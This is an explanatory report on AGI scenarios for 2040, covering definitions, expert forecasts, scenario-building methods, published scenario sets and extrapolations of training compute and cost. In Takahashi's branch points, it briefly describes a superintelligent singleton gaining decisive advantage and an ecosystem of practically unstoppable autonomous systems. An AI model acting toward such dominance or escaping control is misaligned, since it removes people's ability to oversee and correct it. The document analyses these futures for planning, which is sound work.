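# Scenarios for artificial general intelligence by 2040: limited, expensive and explosive development

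## What AGI scenarios describe and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. Experts disagree about when AGI will arrive, and some think it already has. Governments, research institutes and forecasting groups therefore write scenarios, which are accounts of how AI might develop over the next ten or fifteen years and what would follow. In some scenarios, AI does not reach general human ability. In others, it reaches that level but costs too much for most uses, or it takes over AI research and improves so fast that the economy grows faster than ever before.

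Most people who need such accounts have to make decisions now and live with the results in 2040. A grid operator, for example, has to decide whether to build for the growth of AI data centres. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND Europe, cites an estimate that these centres could need 68 gigawatts of peak power worldwide by 2027 if chip supply keeps growing quickly. That is slightly more than Poland's total power capacity. If the operator builds for such growth and it stops, it will have paid for lines and power stations with few customers, but if it waits, it may lose the data centres to places with power to spare. American companies have already signed contracts for several gigawatts in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates.

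A pension system that pays today's retirees out of today's wages depends on how many people work. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute (which collects predictions from experts) and several universities surveyed 69 economists about this. The economists expected US labour force participation to fall from about 61.9 percent now to 59.3 percent by 2030 if AI progress is rapid, according to Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports that, in the same survey, the fastest scenarios could also lift growth to levels not seen since the Second World War. The pension system would then have fewer contributors in a richer country, and whether it gains or loses would depend on who gets the new income and how the state taxes it.

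The range is much wider by 2040. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out growth paths taken from several AI scenarios. If world output keeps to its historical trend of 2.07 percent a year, the economy of 2040 will be about 1.4 times as large as that of 2025. If automation spreads over 20 years and growth climbs gradually towards 18 percent, it will be about three times as large. If growth jumps to 15 percent in 2027 and 30 percent from 2028, a path modelled on an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, it will be about 36 times as large. These multiples are only calculations from assumed growth rates, but no single pension formula suits all of them.

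Legislators have a similar problem. A rule that covers only systems above some level of ability applies to nothing if AI stalls below that level, and a regulator who reviews the technology once a year will respond too late if it changes within weeks.

### Scenarios, forecasts and recommendations

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future that follows from stated assumptions. It carries no probability unless its authors give one. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, wrote a scenario called "Progress stalls", which appears in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In this scenario, the existing ways of building AI hit fundamental limits after 2025. In 2030 AI systems can quickly do tasks that take people hours, but they still make things up and need a lot of human help. The OECD compares this to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then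 levelled off at about 500 knots. The OECD calls this scenario plausible, along with three other classes of scenario, but that does not imply that it is likely.

A forecast is a statement of how likely an event is, or when to expect it. AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published a survey round in September 2026 with answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives the result as an even chance by 2042 that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than humans.

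A recommendation states what somebody ought to do, but it can look like a forecast when it is told as a story. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a detailed narrative in which the American and Chinese governments act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a proposal for slowing development. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". Someone who saw only the title could easily take 2040 for the date the group expects.

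In practice, studies mix the three kinds of statement. The economists in the labour study gave their rapid-progress scenario a 14 percent probability, and their participation figure is a forecast that assumes that scenario. A planner can use such a number as long as the assumption is stated with it.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues advise planners to treat forecasts mainly as material for scenarios. They point out that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. A decision-maker also learns little from a forecast alone about whether a given action would change the outcome. This seems right, but a ministry with a finite budget cannot prepare equally for everything plausible, so it needs some rough sense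 of likelihood to divide the money. Sarma and colleagues allow for this, since they hold that trends in computing power and investment have predictive value.

### What counts as AGI

This section opens with the working definition used by Negele and colleagues. OpenAI instead defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which arguably includes physical labour as well. Negele and colleagues sort the various milestones by what AI has to match: AI research itself, then the desk-based part of all science, then cognitive work in general, then all work, including physical work. They think AI could plausibly reach them in that order, because progress is fastest where success is easy to check and data are easy to obtain or generate. If so, people could disagree for years about whether AGI has arrived, even while agreeing on what AI can do.

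Forecast dates depend heavily on the level of capability being forecast. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) use a low threshold. They had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. They project that, if recent trends persist, AI will complete most such tasks at "minimally sufficient quality" with 88 to 97 percent success by 2030. Negele and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will be able to do most useful cognitive work between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When asked instead about the automation of every occupation, they gave the same odds for 2098.

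That last gap is odd because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues, discussing an earlier round with the same pattern (2047 against 2116), attribute the later date to the fact that full automation of labour also requires deployment. But that explanation is a poor fit for the question as Portfolio reports it, which was when occupations *can* be automated. According to the survey, the reason for the gap is unclear, and differences in definition and wording may account for part of it. Sarma and colleagues report that framing the same definition differently can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years.

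Cost is the part of a definition most easily left out. The survey's term is "high-level machine intelligence", which Sarma and colleagues at one point define as machines outperforming humans at every task, leaving out "more cheaply". Elsewhere they use the term for systems that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, which is an even lower bar. A system that outperformed humans at every task but cost ten times the human wage would meet their first definition but not the survey's. Because the survey combines performance and cost in one question, its date cannot show how many years the cost condition adds.

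Ordinary life may not change on any of these dates. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of an ability, probably inside the company that developed it, from its use in widespread products and from measurable effects on productivity or jobs. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector lagged adoption by two to four decades. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the lag for electricity is a poor guide to how long the lag for AGI will be. Planners can still use the distinction to decide what to watch. Safety rules have to respond to the first existence of a dangerous ability, while education and labour policy can wait for effects in the economy.

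Superintelligence is AI that clearly exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Definitions of it are even vaguer than definitions of AGI, but people do distinguish the two. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* summarises an online poll of 103 AI researchers, which the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. In the poll, 22.3 percent thought that AGI already exists, but only 5.9 percent thought that superintelligence does. The poll used a fairly undemanding definition of AGI, a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The percentages are rough because the sample was small.

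### Ability, cost and speed

Scenarios for 2040 differ in what AI can do, what it costs to run, and how fast both change. What AI can do depends partly on how much a user spends. Developers can get better results by letting a model reason for longer or run many attempts in parallel, but both raise the inference cost, which is the cost of running a trained model on a task. Negele and colleagues observed in late 2025 that models could seldom make good use of more than a few euros' worth of computing at once, while some problems, such as finding a cure for a disease, might justify spending more than a million.

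Whether an AI system is worth using for a task depends on both its ability and its cost. If an attempt costs *c* to run and *v* for a person to check, and succeeds with probability *p*, a finished task costs (*c* + *v*) / *p* on average, assuming that attempts are independent and the checker catches every failure. With invented figures of €300 to run, €50 to check and a success rate of 50 percent, a finished task costs €700. If a person does the same job for €400, an employer has no financial reason to use the AI system, even though it can do the work. If the running cost fell to €30 and the success rate rose to 90 percent, a finished task would cost about €89.

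Speed matters most if AI does the research that improves AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives three reasons why this work might be automated before most other work: it is largely digital, it has many clear measures of success, and it is the work that AI companies know best. AI already does part of it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a statement by the AI developer Anthropic that its model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of November 2026. However, writing code is a smaller part of the research than choosing what to investigate and judging the results.

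The limited, expensive and explosive paths are combinations of these quantities.

| Path | What AI can do in 2040 | What it costs to run | How fast both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Less than humans over the full range of cognitive work, though it may excel at parts | Often little; cost is not the main obstacle | Progress slows or stops before general ability |
| Expensive | Most useful cognitive work | More than human labour for most tasks, or supply is scarce | Ability keeps rising, but cost falls too slowly for wide use |
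| Explosive | Far more than the best humans in nearly every field | Falls quickly as AI finds savings | Each improvement speeds up the next |

The three scenarios do not cover every case. AI could become general and cheap while still improving at an ordinary pace, which is roughly what the growth path with 20 years of automation assumes. That future lies between the expensive scenario and the explosive one. One scenario can also turn into another, since a system that is too expensive in 2032 may be cheap by 2040. Published sets of scenarios divide the possibilities differently. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, separates futures in which automated research drives rapid growth in ability from those in which progress plateaus, and then divides them by whether one actor or many control the technology.

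### Why 2040

A plan that runs to 2040 covers the whole window that Negele and colleagues propose for AGI. To set that window, they reviewed expert forecasts, then looked for a bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms that would clearly stop progress earlier, and found none. They state that they do not consider AGI likely or inevitable on any particular timeline, and they acknowledge the argument that it may need several new paradigms and take far longer. They ask European policy makers to treat AGI within this window as a working scenario, and they recommend that the President of the European Commission order an AGI preparedness report.

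The 2040 date also suits long-term planning. Power stations and transmission lines take years to build and then run for decades, and Negele and colleagues note that going from 100,000 AI chips to a million may require new power plants, whereas earlier expansions needed only new servers. A worker aged 51 in 2026 turns 65 in 2040. The assumptions behind laws and budgets can become outdated much sooner. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, told a conference in 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current seven-year budget, it expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. With that budget still running, she now expected this within a year.

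Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which experts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. In October and November 2023, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked technology experts how AI would have changed life by 2040. Rainie and Anderson (2024), in *Experts Imagine the Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040*, describe the sample of 328 as nonrandom, so its percentages describe only the people who answered. Majorities expected AI to do more harm than good in privacy, wealth inequality and elections, and to bring mostly benefits in healthcare and the economy.

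Of the 231 respondents who answered the question on AGI, 45 percent thought a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved was likely, 49 percent thought it unlikely, and 6 percent did not know. Because definitions of AGI differ so much, a consensus that it has arrived could come well after AGI itself, so the 49 percent did not necessarily expect a limited path. The canvassing took place before the reasoning models of 2024 and later. The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked a standing panel its own 2040 question about AI's effect on human society, first in summer 2025 and again for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

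Forecasters may also favour such dates simply because they tend to place AGI some 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked. Sarma and colleagues mention this finding, which comes from a limited set of old predictions. The AI Impacts figure of 2042, given in 2024, is 18 years ahead and fits the pattern. The survey's history fits less well. The researchers' even-odds date was 2061 in 2016 and has become earlier in each later round, whereas it would have become later if they had always placed AGI the same number of years ahead.

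## How sets of AGI scenarios are built

Scenario builders start by listing drivers, the factors that could affect the outcome by the chosen year. For AI in 2040, these would include chips and electricity, investment, new training methods, regulation, relations between the United States and China, and people's willingness to use the technology. A serious list has dozens of entries. Even 20 drivers with only two possible outcomes each would allow just over a million futures, so most of the work is deciding what to leave out.

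The builders sort the drivers by how much the outcome depends on them and how hard they are to foresee. Ageing matters a great deal to a pension system, but statisticians can already count the people who will turn 65 in 2040, so ageing is the same in every scenario. The builders can leave out a driver that is hard to foresee but makes little difference. Drivers that are both influential and hard to foresee are called critical uncertainties.

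Scenario builders often phrase uncertainties as questions. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* asks how far nations will cooperate on AI, and whether competition and militarisation will make conflict worse. It also asks whether AI will complement human labour or substitute for it. Cooperation is largely a political choice, whereas the effect on workers depends partly on how capable and cheap AI becomes, and capability already varies between the scenarios. Builders who treat the labour question as independent of capability can produce an inconsistent scenario, in which AI can do very little but has replaced nearly all workers.

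### Two uncertainties on a grid

The simplest way to turn uncertainties into scenarios is to pick two, give each a high and a low value, and make each of the four combinations a scenario.

The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of the EU, built such a grid for 2035 by crossing geopolitical tension with social acceptance of AI (EESC, 2024). The corner with low tension and high acceptance is titled "Artificial intelligence for all". In this scenario, international relations recover from the turbulence of the 2020s because people facing shared problems, from the climate crisis to the rapid introduction of AI, become convinced that worldwide cooperation and common standards are in everyone's interest. Europe remains a considerable economic and regulatory power, and AI develops and spreads throughout the period without slowing.

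The pace of AI is not an axis of this grid, and in this corner it is part of the background. That choice is reasonable for the committee, which represents employers, trade unions and civil society groups. Their members have some influence over whether people accept AI but very little over how fast it improves. But no corner shows an electricity grid operator what would happen to its investments if AI stalled.

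A scenario grid for 2040 can be built without an axis for AI's ability. In a contribution to Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future project, the futurist Jamais Cascio names two critical uncertainties. The first is whether citizens can see the role AI plays in their lives and, ideally, choose how it is used. The second is whether AI can recognise and refuse instructions that would lead to violations of law or human rights. He summarises them as "can humans say 'no' to AI, and can AI say 'no' to humans?" He adds that the second does not depend on AGI, since a system with no mind of its own could still work out that an order would have an illegal result. If only people can refuse, the main danger comes from whoever gives the AI its orders, whereas people depend on the AI's judgement if only it can refuse. Either situation could arise under limited or explosive development.

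A grid also works badly when its two axes are correlated. Suppose high and low tension are equally likely, and high tension brings low acceptance 80 percent of the time, while low tension brings high acceptance 80 percent of the time. Two corners then have a 40 percent chance each and the other two 10 percent each. The grid still shows all four as the same size, and its builders have to write a scenario for each.

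### Three uncertainties and 27 combinations

Morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, allows more uncertainties and more values for each. The builders draw a table with one column per uncertainty and list its possible values underneath. Each combination of one value from every column is a candidate scenario, and the builders strike out combinations that make no sense. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind the Centre for Future Generations' set, used this method together with expert consultation.

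A small invented case shows the procedure.

| Pace of progress to 2040 | Running cost for the tasks AI can do | Who controls the leading systems |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls before general ability | Below human labour | One company or state |
| Steady, and reaches general ability | About the same | A few |
| AI speeds up its own development | Above human labour | Many |

Three columns with three values each give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. The builders then look for pairs of values that cannot occur together. Each such pair removes three combinations, one for each value in the remaining column, or fewer if an earlier pair has already removed some of them.

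| Pair struck out | Reason | Combinations removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up its own development; cost above human labour | Automated research needs very many AI researchers running at once, and at that price a company would hire people | 3 | 24 |
| Cost above human labour; many controllers | Few organisations could afford to run the systems | 2 | 22 |
| Progress stalls; one controller | Rivals catch up once the leader stops moving | 3 | 19 |
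| AI speeds up its own development; many controllers | Whoever starts first pulls away from the rest | 2 | 17 |

These pairs are all logically possible, and the reasons for excluding them are claims about the world. For example, a company might well pay more than a human salary for an AI researcher that works ten times as fast. Anyone who believes this would drop the first rule and have 19 combinations left. People who disagree about such claims will build different sets from the same table, so a good set includes a list of its exclusions. Without that list, readers cannot tell whether the builders rejected a missing future or never thought of it.

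Checking pairs saves no work in a case this small, because there are 27 combinations and 27 pairs. With seven uncertainties of three values each, there are 2,187 combinations but only 189 pairs, which a group of experts can check in a day or two.

Checking outcomes in pairs does not catch every inconsistency. For example, steady progress is compatible with a single controller if the systems are so expensive that nobody else can run them, and low cost is compatible with a single controller if the leader's progress accelerates so much that nobody can catch up. But if progress is steady and cost is low, neither explanation applies, and it is hard to see what would keep competitors out until 2040. Removing the combination of steady progress, low cost and a single controller leaves 16.

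Of these, five belong to the limited path, two to the expensive path and four to the explosive path. In the other five, AI reaches general ability at an ordinary pace and costs no more than people do. Such counts depend on how the table's rows are divided, so they don't measure how likely each path is. The expensive path has few combinations because the table has only one row for high cost. Splitting that row into "twice the human wage" and "ten times the human wage" would double the path's combinations without making it more likely.

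### Choosing a few and writing them

Nobody can plan against 16 futures, so the builders choose a handful. One way is to choose combinations that are as far apart as possible. In the invented case, these three have no value in common and use all nine between them:

- progress stalls, cost is about the same as human labour, and many control the technology;
- progress is steady, cost is above human labour, and a few control it;
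- AI speeds up its own development, cost is below human labour, and one company or state controls it.

This covers a wide range of possibilities with little reading. But if a policy succeeds in the first future and fails in the third, a planner can't tell why, because everything differs between them. To find out whether control matters, the planner needs two futures that differ only in control. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* partly meets this need by giving each of its five scenarios two endings, which share the same history until late in the scenario.

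Builders select scenarios for more than their likelihood. The Centre chose its scenarios to be plausible, diverse and thought-provoking. Choosing widely spaced scenarios favours the edges of the range, so a set may leave out the most probable future. Its builders did not design it for readers to pick out a "realistic" scenario in the middle.

The last step is to write the storylines. Each combination describes the world in 2040, and its storyline explains how the world got there through a series of events, each of which could plausibly cause the next. Writing the storyline often exposes problems that the table did not. If the final state requires a hundred new power stations and the story leaves four years to build them, the combination must be dropped or the dates changed. Some authors skip the table and work forwards from the present. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025)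 aimed for predictive accuracy. They wrote one storyline period by period, scrapped it and started again, then added a second ending.

Detail makes a storyline more useful for testing a plan but less likely to come true. A story that depends on ten independent developments, each with an 80 percent chance, has about an 11 percent chance of coming true. Psychologists have long found, however, that people often judge a detailed account more probable than a bare one. Planners lose very little if they take the direction of events from a storyline and ignore its exact months.

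### The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research organisation, published a set of five scenarios in July 2025. They cover roughly the next decade and range from a new AI winter, a period in which progress stalls and enthusiasm fades, to an intelligence explosion. The scenarios differ in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is.

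The Centre for Future Generations says it gave priority to the scenarios most relevant to policymaking because reports about what AI can do conflict. It compares its approach with the oil company Shell's scenarios, the pathways that climate scientists use for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and a single storyline that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Emissions and temperature have agreed units, so two teams using climate pathways can check whether they mean the same future, which no set of AI scenarios currently allows.

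Speed and concentration have no such units, and the Centre defines both loosely. "Concentrated" could mean that one company is far ahead, that three companies own most of the computing power, or that a government has taken charge of the leading laboratory. A competition authority would need to respond quite differently to each. Loosely defined axes do little harm in a workshop, where people can argue about what they mean, but they make it harder to judge in 2030 which of the five scenarios is closest to what has happened.

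According to the Centre for Future Generations' *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, all five scenarios involve significant transformation, whatever level of AI capability they assume. The press release presents this as a finding and criticises European policymakers who still assume business as usual. But five scenarios cannot show that a sixth is impossible, and business as usual may be missing simply because nobody included it. The Centre also argues that today's systems could already bring about large changes without any further breakthrough. Its conclusion would have to rest on that argument alone, which depends on how quickly organisations adopt existing systems.

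### The UK's five scenarios for 2030

The updated set from the UK's Government Office for Science, dated June 2026, reaches only to 2030. It too has five scenarios, which fall into three groups according to whether progress in AI capability has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030, compared with current trends. Scenarios within a group differ on other uncertainties. This grouping makes the set easy to use, because a reader can first decide how fast AI will progress and then consider politics and economics.

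The first trajectory combines slowed progress with a level of capability at which AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks. But progress could also slow sharply after AI had overtaken people at most tasks, which would match the trajectory's rate but not its level. A reader who wants to place the real world in this set should therefore decide in advance whether to go by the rate or the level.

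The UK government places a scenario called "Slow Burn" under this trajectory. In it, AI causes less disruption than people expected. Limited adoption brings very little economic gain, job losses are concentrated in certain sectors and roles, and security measures contain most of the harm.

The British and Brussels sets both include a future in which progress falters, but in "Slow Burn" the economy changes little, while the Centre still expects a transformation. The technology may be similar in both accounts, which differ mainly over adoption. A stalled technology can still spread for decades, as passenger aircraft did after their speed levelled off. The time horizons may explain part of the difference, since companies can reorganise around a new tool much more fully in ten years than in four. A labour ministry that reads just one set would miss one of these two economic outcomes for the limited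 path.

The 2030 horizon also limits the set's use for 2040. "Slow Burn" could be the start of any of the three paths. Progress might remain slow, recover and produce general ability at great expense, or take off in 2034 after a change of method. To extend the set, a planner would have to repeat the question about pace for the years after 2030, which would turn three trajectories into nine.

A set of scenarios meant to help UK policymakers plan should leave out new UK policy. If a scenario for 2030 already included a successful national retraining scheme, a department could not use it to see what happens without one, and would be tempted to count the benefits of a programme that nobody has funded. The drawback is that the government in the scenario does nothing in response to events for four years, which no real government would do. The behaviour of other countries can stay in, and the question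 about global cooperation covers it. The AI Futures Project made the opposite choice in *AI 2040*, where the plot is about government action.

### Sets that start from technical limits or from superintelligence

In *Scenarios and Branch Points to Future Machine Intelligence* (2023), the Japanese researcher Koichi Takahashi derived four scenarios from technical branch points.

- **Singleton:** the first superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over everyone else and remains the only one.
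- **Multipolar:** such dominance is technically possible, but politics or the interaction between AI systems prevents it.
- **Ecosystem:** dominance by one system is technically impossible, and many autonomous systems depend on one another in a way that makes them practically unstoppable.
- **Upper bound:** AI that humans design, along with anything it designs in turn, can never rise above a level below that of humans.

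Six constraints determine which branch the world takes: an AI system's autonomy, its ability to improve its own structure, thermodynamic efficiency (how much computation a given amount of energy can support), the updating of physical infrastructure, relative advantage over others, and locality (the limits that distance places on a system's parts working together). For instance, a hard limit on self-improvement would make the singleton much less plausible, however badly governments behave.

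An advantage of this approach is that research could in principle settle several of the branch points, unlike questions about future relations between the US and China. For planning, though, the upper bound is stronger than necessary, because it rules out human-level AI permanently, while the limited path only requires that AI remain below that level in 2040. Someone who rejects the upper bound on philosophical grounds may still expect AI progress to be disappointing over the next 14 years.

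Sets of scenarios that end in a singularity predate the current wave of interest in AGI. The Netherlands Study Centre for Technology Trends (STT), a foresight foundation, published such a set in 2020.

The Norwegian Board of Technology, which advises Norway's parliament, has chosen a more participatory method. Its AGI project began in May 2025. The Board says the project will produce a working definition of AGI, a short report, and scenarios for areas such as research, healthcare, public administration and national security. These draw on an expert group, workshops with stakeholders and citizens, and open discussions. Citizens know better than engineers what would make them trust an automated benefits office, though they are unlikely to improve an estimate of chip supply. The project has run longer than planned. EPTA's *Scenarios for Artificial General Intelligence*, an entry in the project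 database of Europe's parliamentary technology assessment offices, gives October 2026 as the end date, while an earlier version gave November 2025. The Board's English publication list contains no scenario set from the project, though it includes a report on 35 cases in which the Board used AI for its own work, including scenario development.

In December 2025, the Norwegian Board of Technology and Norway's national human rights institution published a different set of scenarios, *Superintelligence, Power and Human Rights*. Superintelligence exists by 2030 in all of them, and they differ in who controls it: companies, states, global cooperation or an ecosystem of diverse actors. The Norwegian text describes the fourth case less favourably, as one in which nobody is in control. Holding AI ability constant is a sensible way to study human rights, because any difference between the scenarios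 then comes from who holds power. However, the set doesn't help anyone decide what to do if superintelligence doesn't arrive.

### Which paths the sets cover

None of these sets distinguishes its scenarios mainly by running cost, so the expensive path doesn't clearly fit into any of them. Scenario builders tend to rank futures by what AI can do and treat price as a detail of adoption. A finance ministry could approximate the expensive path by taking the UK's "continued" trajectory and assuming that few employers can afford the best systems. This would be a rough approximation, because a shortage of affordable AI also affects who controls it and which tasks it does first. The ministry could instead add cost as a separate uncertainty, as in the invented case above, and work through the combinations again.

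| Set | Limited path | Expensive path | Explosive path | Paths without a distinct scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations, next decade | Progress plateaus or enters a new AI winter | No dimension for cost | Intelligence explosion | Expensive |
| UK government, 2030 | Progress has slowed | Trajectories sorted by capability only | Progress has taken off | Expensive |
| Takahashi | Upper bound, in a permanent form | Energy efficiency appears as a constraint, not as an outcome | Closest are the singleton and multipolar outcomes | Expensive |
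| Norwegian Board of Technology, superintelligence in 2030 | None | None | Superintelligence exists in all four scenarios | Limited and expensive |
| EESC, 2035 | No axis for ability | No axis for cost | No axis for pace | All three |
| Cascio's grid, 2040 | No axis for ability | No axis for cost | No axis for pace | All three |

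## How far computing power, money and better algorithms can carry AI by 2040

The scenario sets that sort futures by the pace of AI leave that pace open. Researchers can estimate part of it, because AI has improved largely through bigger training runs. In a training run, chips adjust a model's internal numbers over and over until the model does well on a large body of data. More arithmetic generally gives a more capable model, and arithmetic costs money. The standard accounting has three factors:

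effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Spending multiplied by computation per dollar gives the amount of arithmetic the chips do. Algorithmic efficiency is the arithmetic a given result needed in a base year divided by the arithmetic it needs now. If a developer spends twice as much, on chips that give twice as much computation per dollar, with methods that need half the arithmetic, effective compute rises eightfold. Growth factors multiply in the same way.

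### How fast each factor has grown

According to *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six times. The cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year over the same period, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. These figures are consistent, since multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in performance per dollar gives about 5.2.

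Computation per dollar is the steadiest factor over long periods, though not from one year to the next. Epoch AI measures it by dividing the combined peak performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid. This ratio hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. With only 12 quarters of data, the 90 percent interval for annual growth runs from 36 to 66 percent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gives a rate close to Epoch AI's, about 1.5 times a year, for six decades of computing hardware, so it is a reasonable figure to carry forward.

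Spending is harder to measure, because the training run that produces a named model is only the last step. Epoch AI points out that developers first pay to run experiments, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. Total spending has grown about as fast as the cost of single training runs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

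Genewein and colleagues put the growth in effective compute at about tenfold a year. They multiply annual gains of 1.5 times from hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from algorithms, then round the product down. Their investment figure covers computing hardware in general. Using Epoch's figure of fivefold annual growth in compute for the largest training runs, with the same threefold gain from algorithms, effective compute for those runs grows fifteenfold a year.

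### Why estimates of algorithmic progress disagree

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, which are similar but do not all measure the same thing. An Epoch estimate, which concerns training, has the computing needed for a fixed result halving every eight months, or 2.8-fold progress a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that progress was fourfold a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues arrived at about threefold in *The Price of Progress* (2025), using the prices of running models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

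Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places many tests of AI on a single scale and finds faster progress than earlier work did, about sixfold a year according to Genewein and colleagues. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gets sixtyfold. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that set a new low for the training compute needed to reach that level.

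Catching up may be easier than leading, because a developer who is behind can train a small model on the output of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with about 3 percent of the training compute. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy. Distillation cannot fully explain the very fast progress that studies find, because some of them try to exclude distilled models and still find it.

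The most important question for 2040 is whether gains from better algorithms depend on growing hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computing for the same result at 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. A single invention can therefore look like years of steady progress if developers keep making their training runs bigger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent improvement would have been much smaller without growth in computing.

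The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolates the result to 10^23. An Epoch article also notes that AI has improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and argues that better data explain that more easily. If most of the gain comes from data, some of it should continue even if hardware progress slows, although making synthetic data also takes computing power.

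### Extending the trend to 2040

If the largest training run cost $0.5 billion in 2025, and each year training compute grows fivefold while computation per dollar grows 1.4-fold, spending has to grow about 3.6-fold a year (5 / 1.4). The cost of one run then passes 1 percent of world output around 2031. Epoch's measured cost growth of 3.5-fold a year gives nearly the same date.

The starting cost is a guess, but a rough check supports it. The largest run Epoch knows of, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. At the 2025 price of an H100, an Nvidia chip from the generation before Blackwell, a dollar bought about 38 billion operations per second at 16-bit precision. If the chip operates for four years at 35 percent of its peak speed, the chip time for that run costs about $300 million. Servers, which include the chips, make up 60 percent of the cost of owning a gigawatt data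 centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so the total is at least $500 million. Even if the true starting cost were four times as high, the cost of the largest run would reach 1 percent of world output only about a year sooner.

The table below is based on the assumptions that world output was $110 trillion in 2025 and grows at its historical rate of 2.07 percent a year, and that the cost of the largest training run grows 3.5-fold a year.

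| Year | Cost of the largest run | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | 0.0005 percent |
| 2028 | $21 billion | 0.02 percent |
| 2031 | $0.9 trillion | 0.7 percent |
| 2032 | $3.2 trillion | 2.5 percent |
| 2035 | $138 trillion | 102 percent |
| 2040 | $72,000 trillion | about 480 times world output |

No country or company can spend more than the whole world produces, so spending growth has to slow before 2035, and in practice well before. One percent of world output is a useful marker, though not a fixed limit, because the AI industry as a whole already invests almost that much each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total capital expenditure on AI (chips, buildings and other lasting equipment) at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026.

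Suppose growth in spending on the largest training run slows in 2031 to match the economy's growth of 2 percent a year. If compute per dollar keeps growing by a factor of 1.49 a year, the largest run's compute grows by a factor of about 1.52 a year and is about 44 times as large in 2040 as in 2031. The low and high ends of Epoch's interval for chips give factors of 19 and 115. The old trend would have given a factor of nearly two million. Even if the economy grew 30 percent a year, the factor of 44 would rise only to about 380, so explosive economic growth would not by itself restore the old pace.

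How much this slows AI depends on how capability responds to effective compute. Epoch's index of general capability, which combines many tests, has risen by a fairly steady 14 points a year since September 2024, while computing power has multiplied. This suggests that multiplying compute by a given factor adds about the same number of points each time. Progress after the slowdown can then be expressed in years at the old pace, assumed here to be fifteenfold growth in effective compute a year.

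| Algorithmic gain after 2031 | Growth in effective compute, 2031 to 2040 | Equivalent at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | about 860,000 times | 5 years |
| 1.5-fold a year | about 1,700 times | 2.7 years |
| None | about 44 times | 1.4 years |

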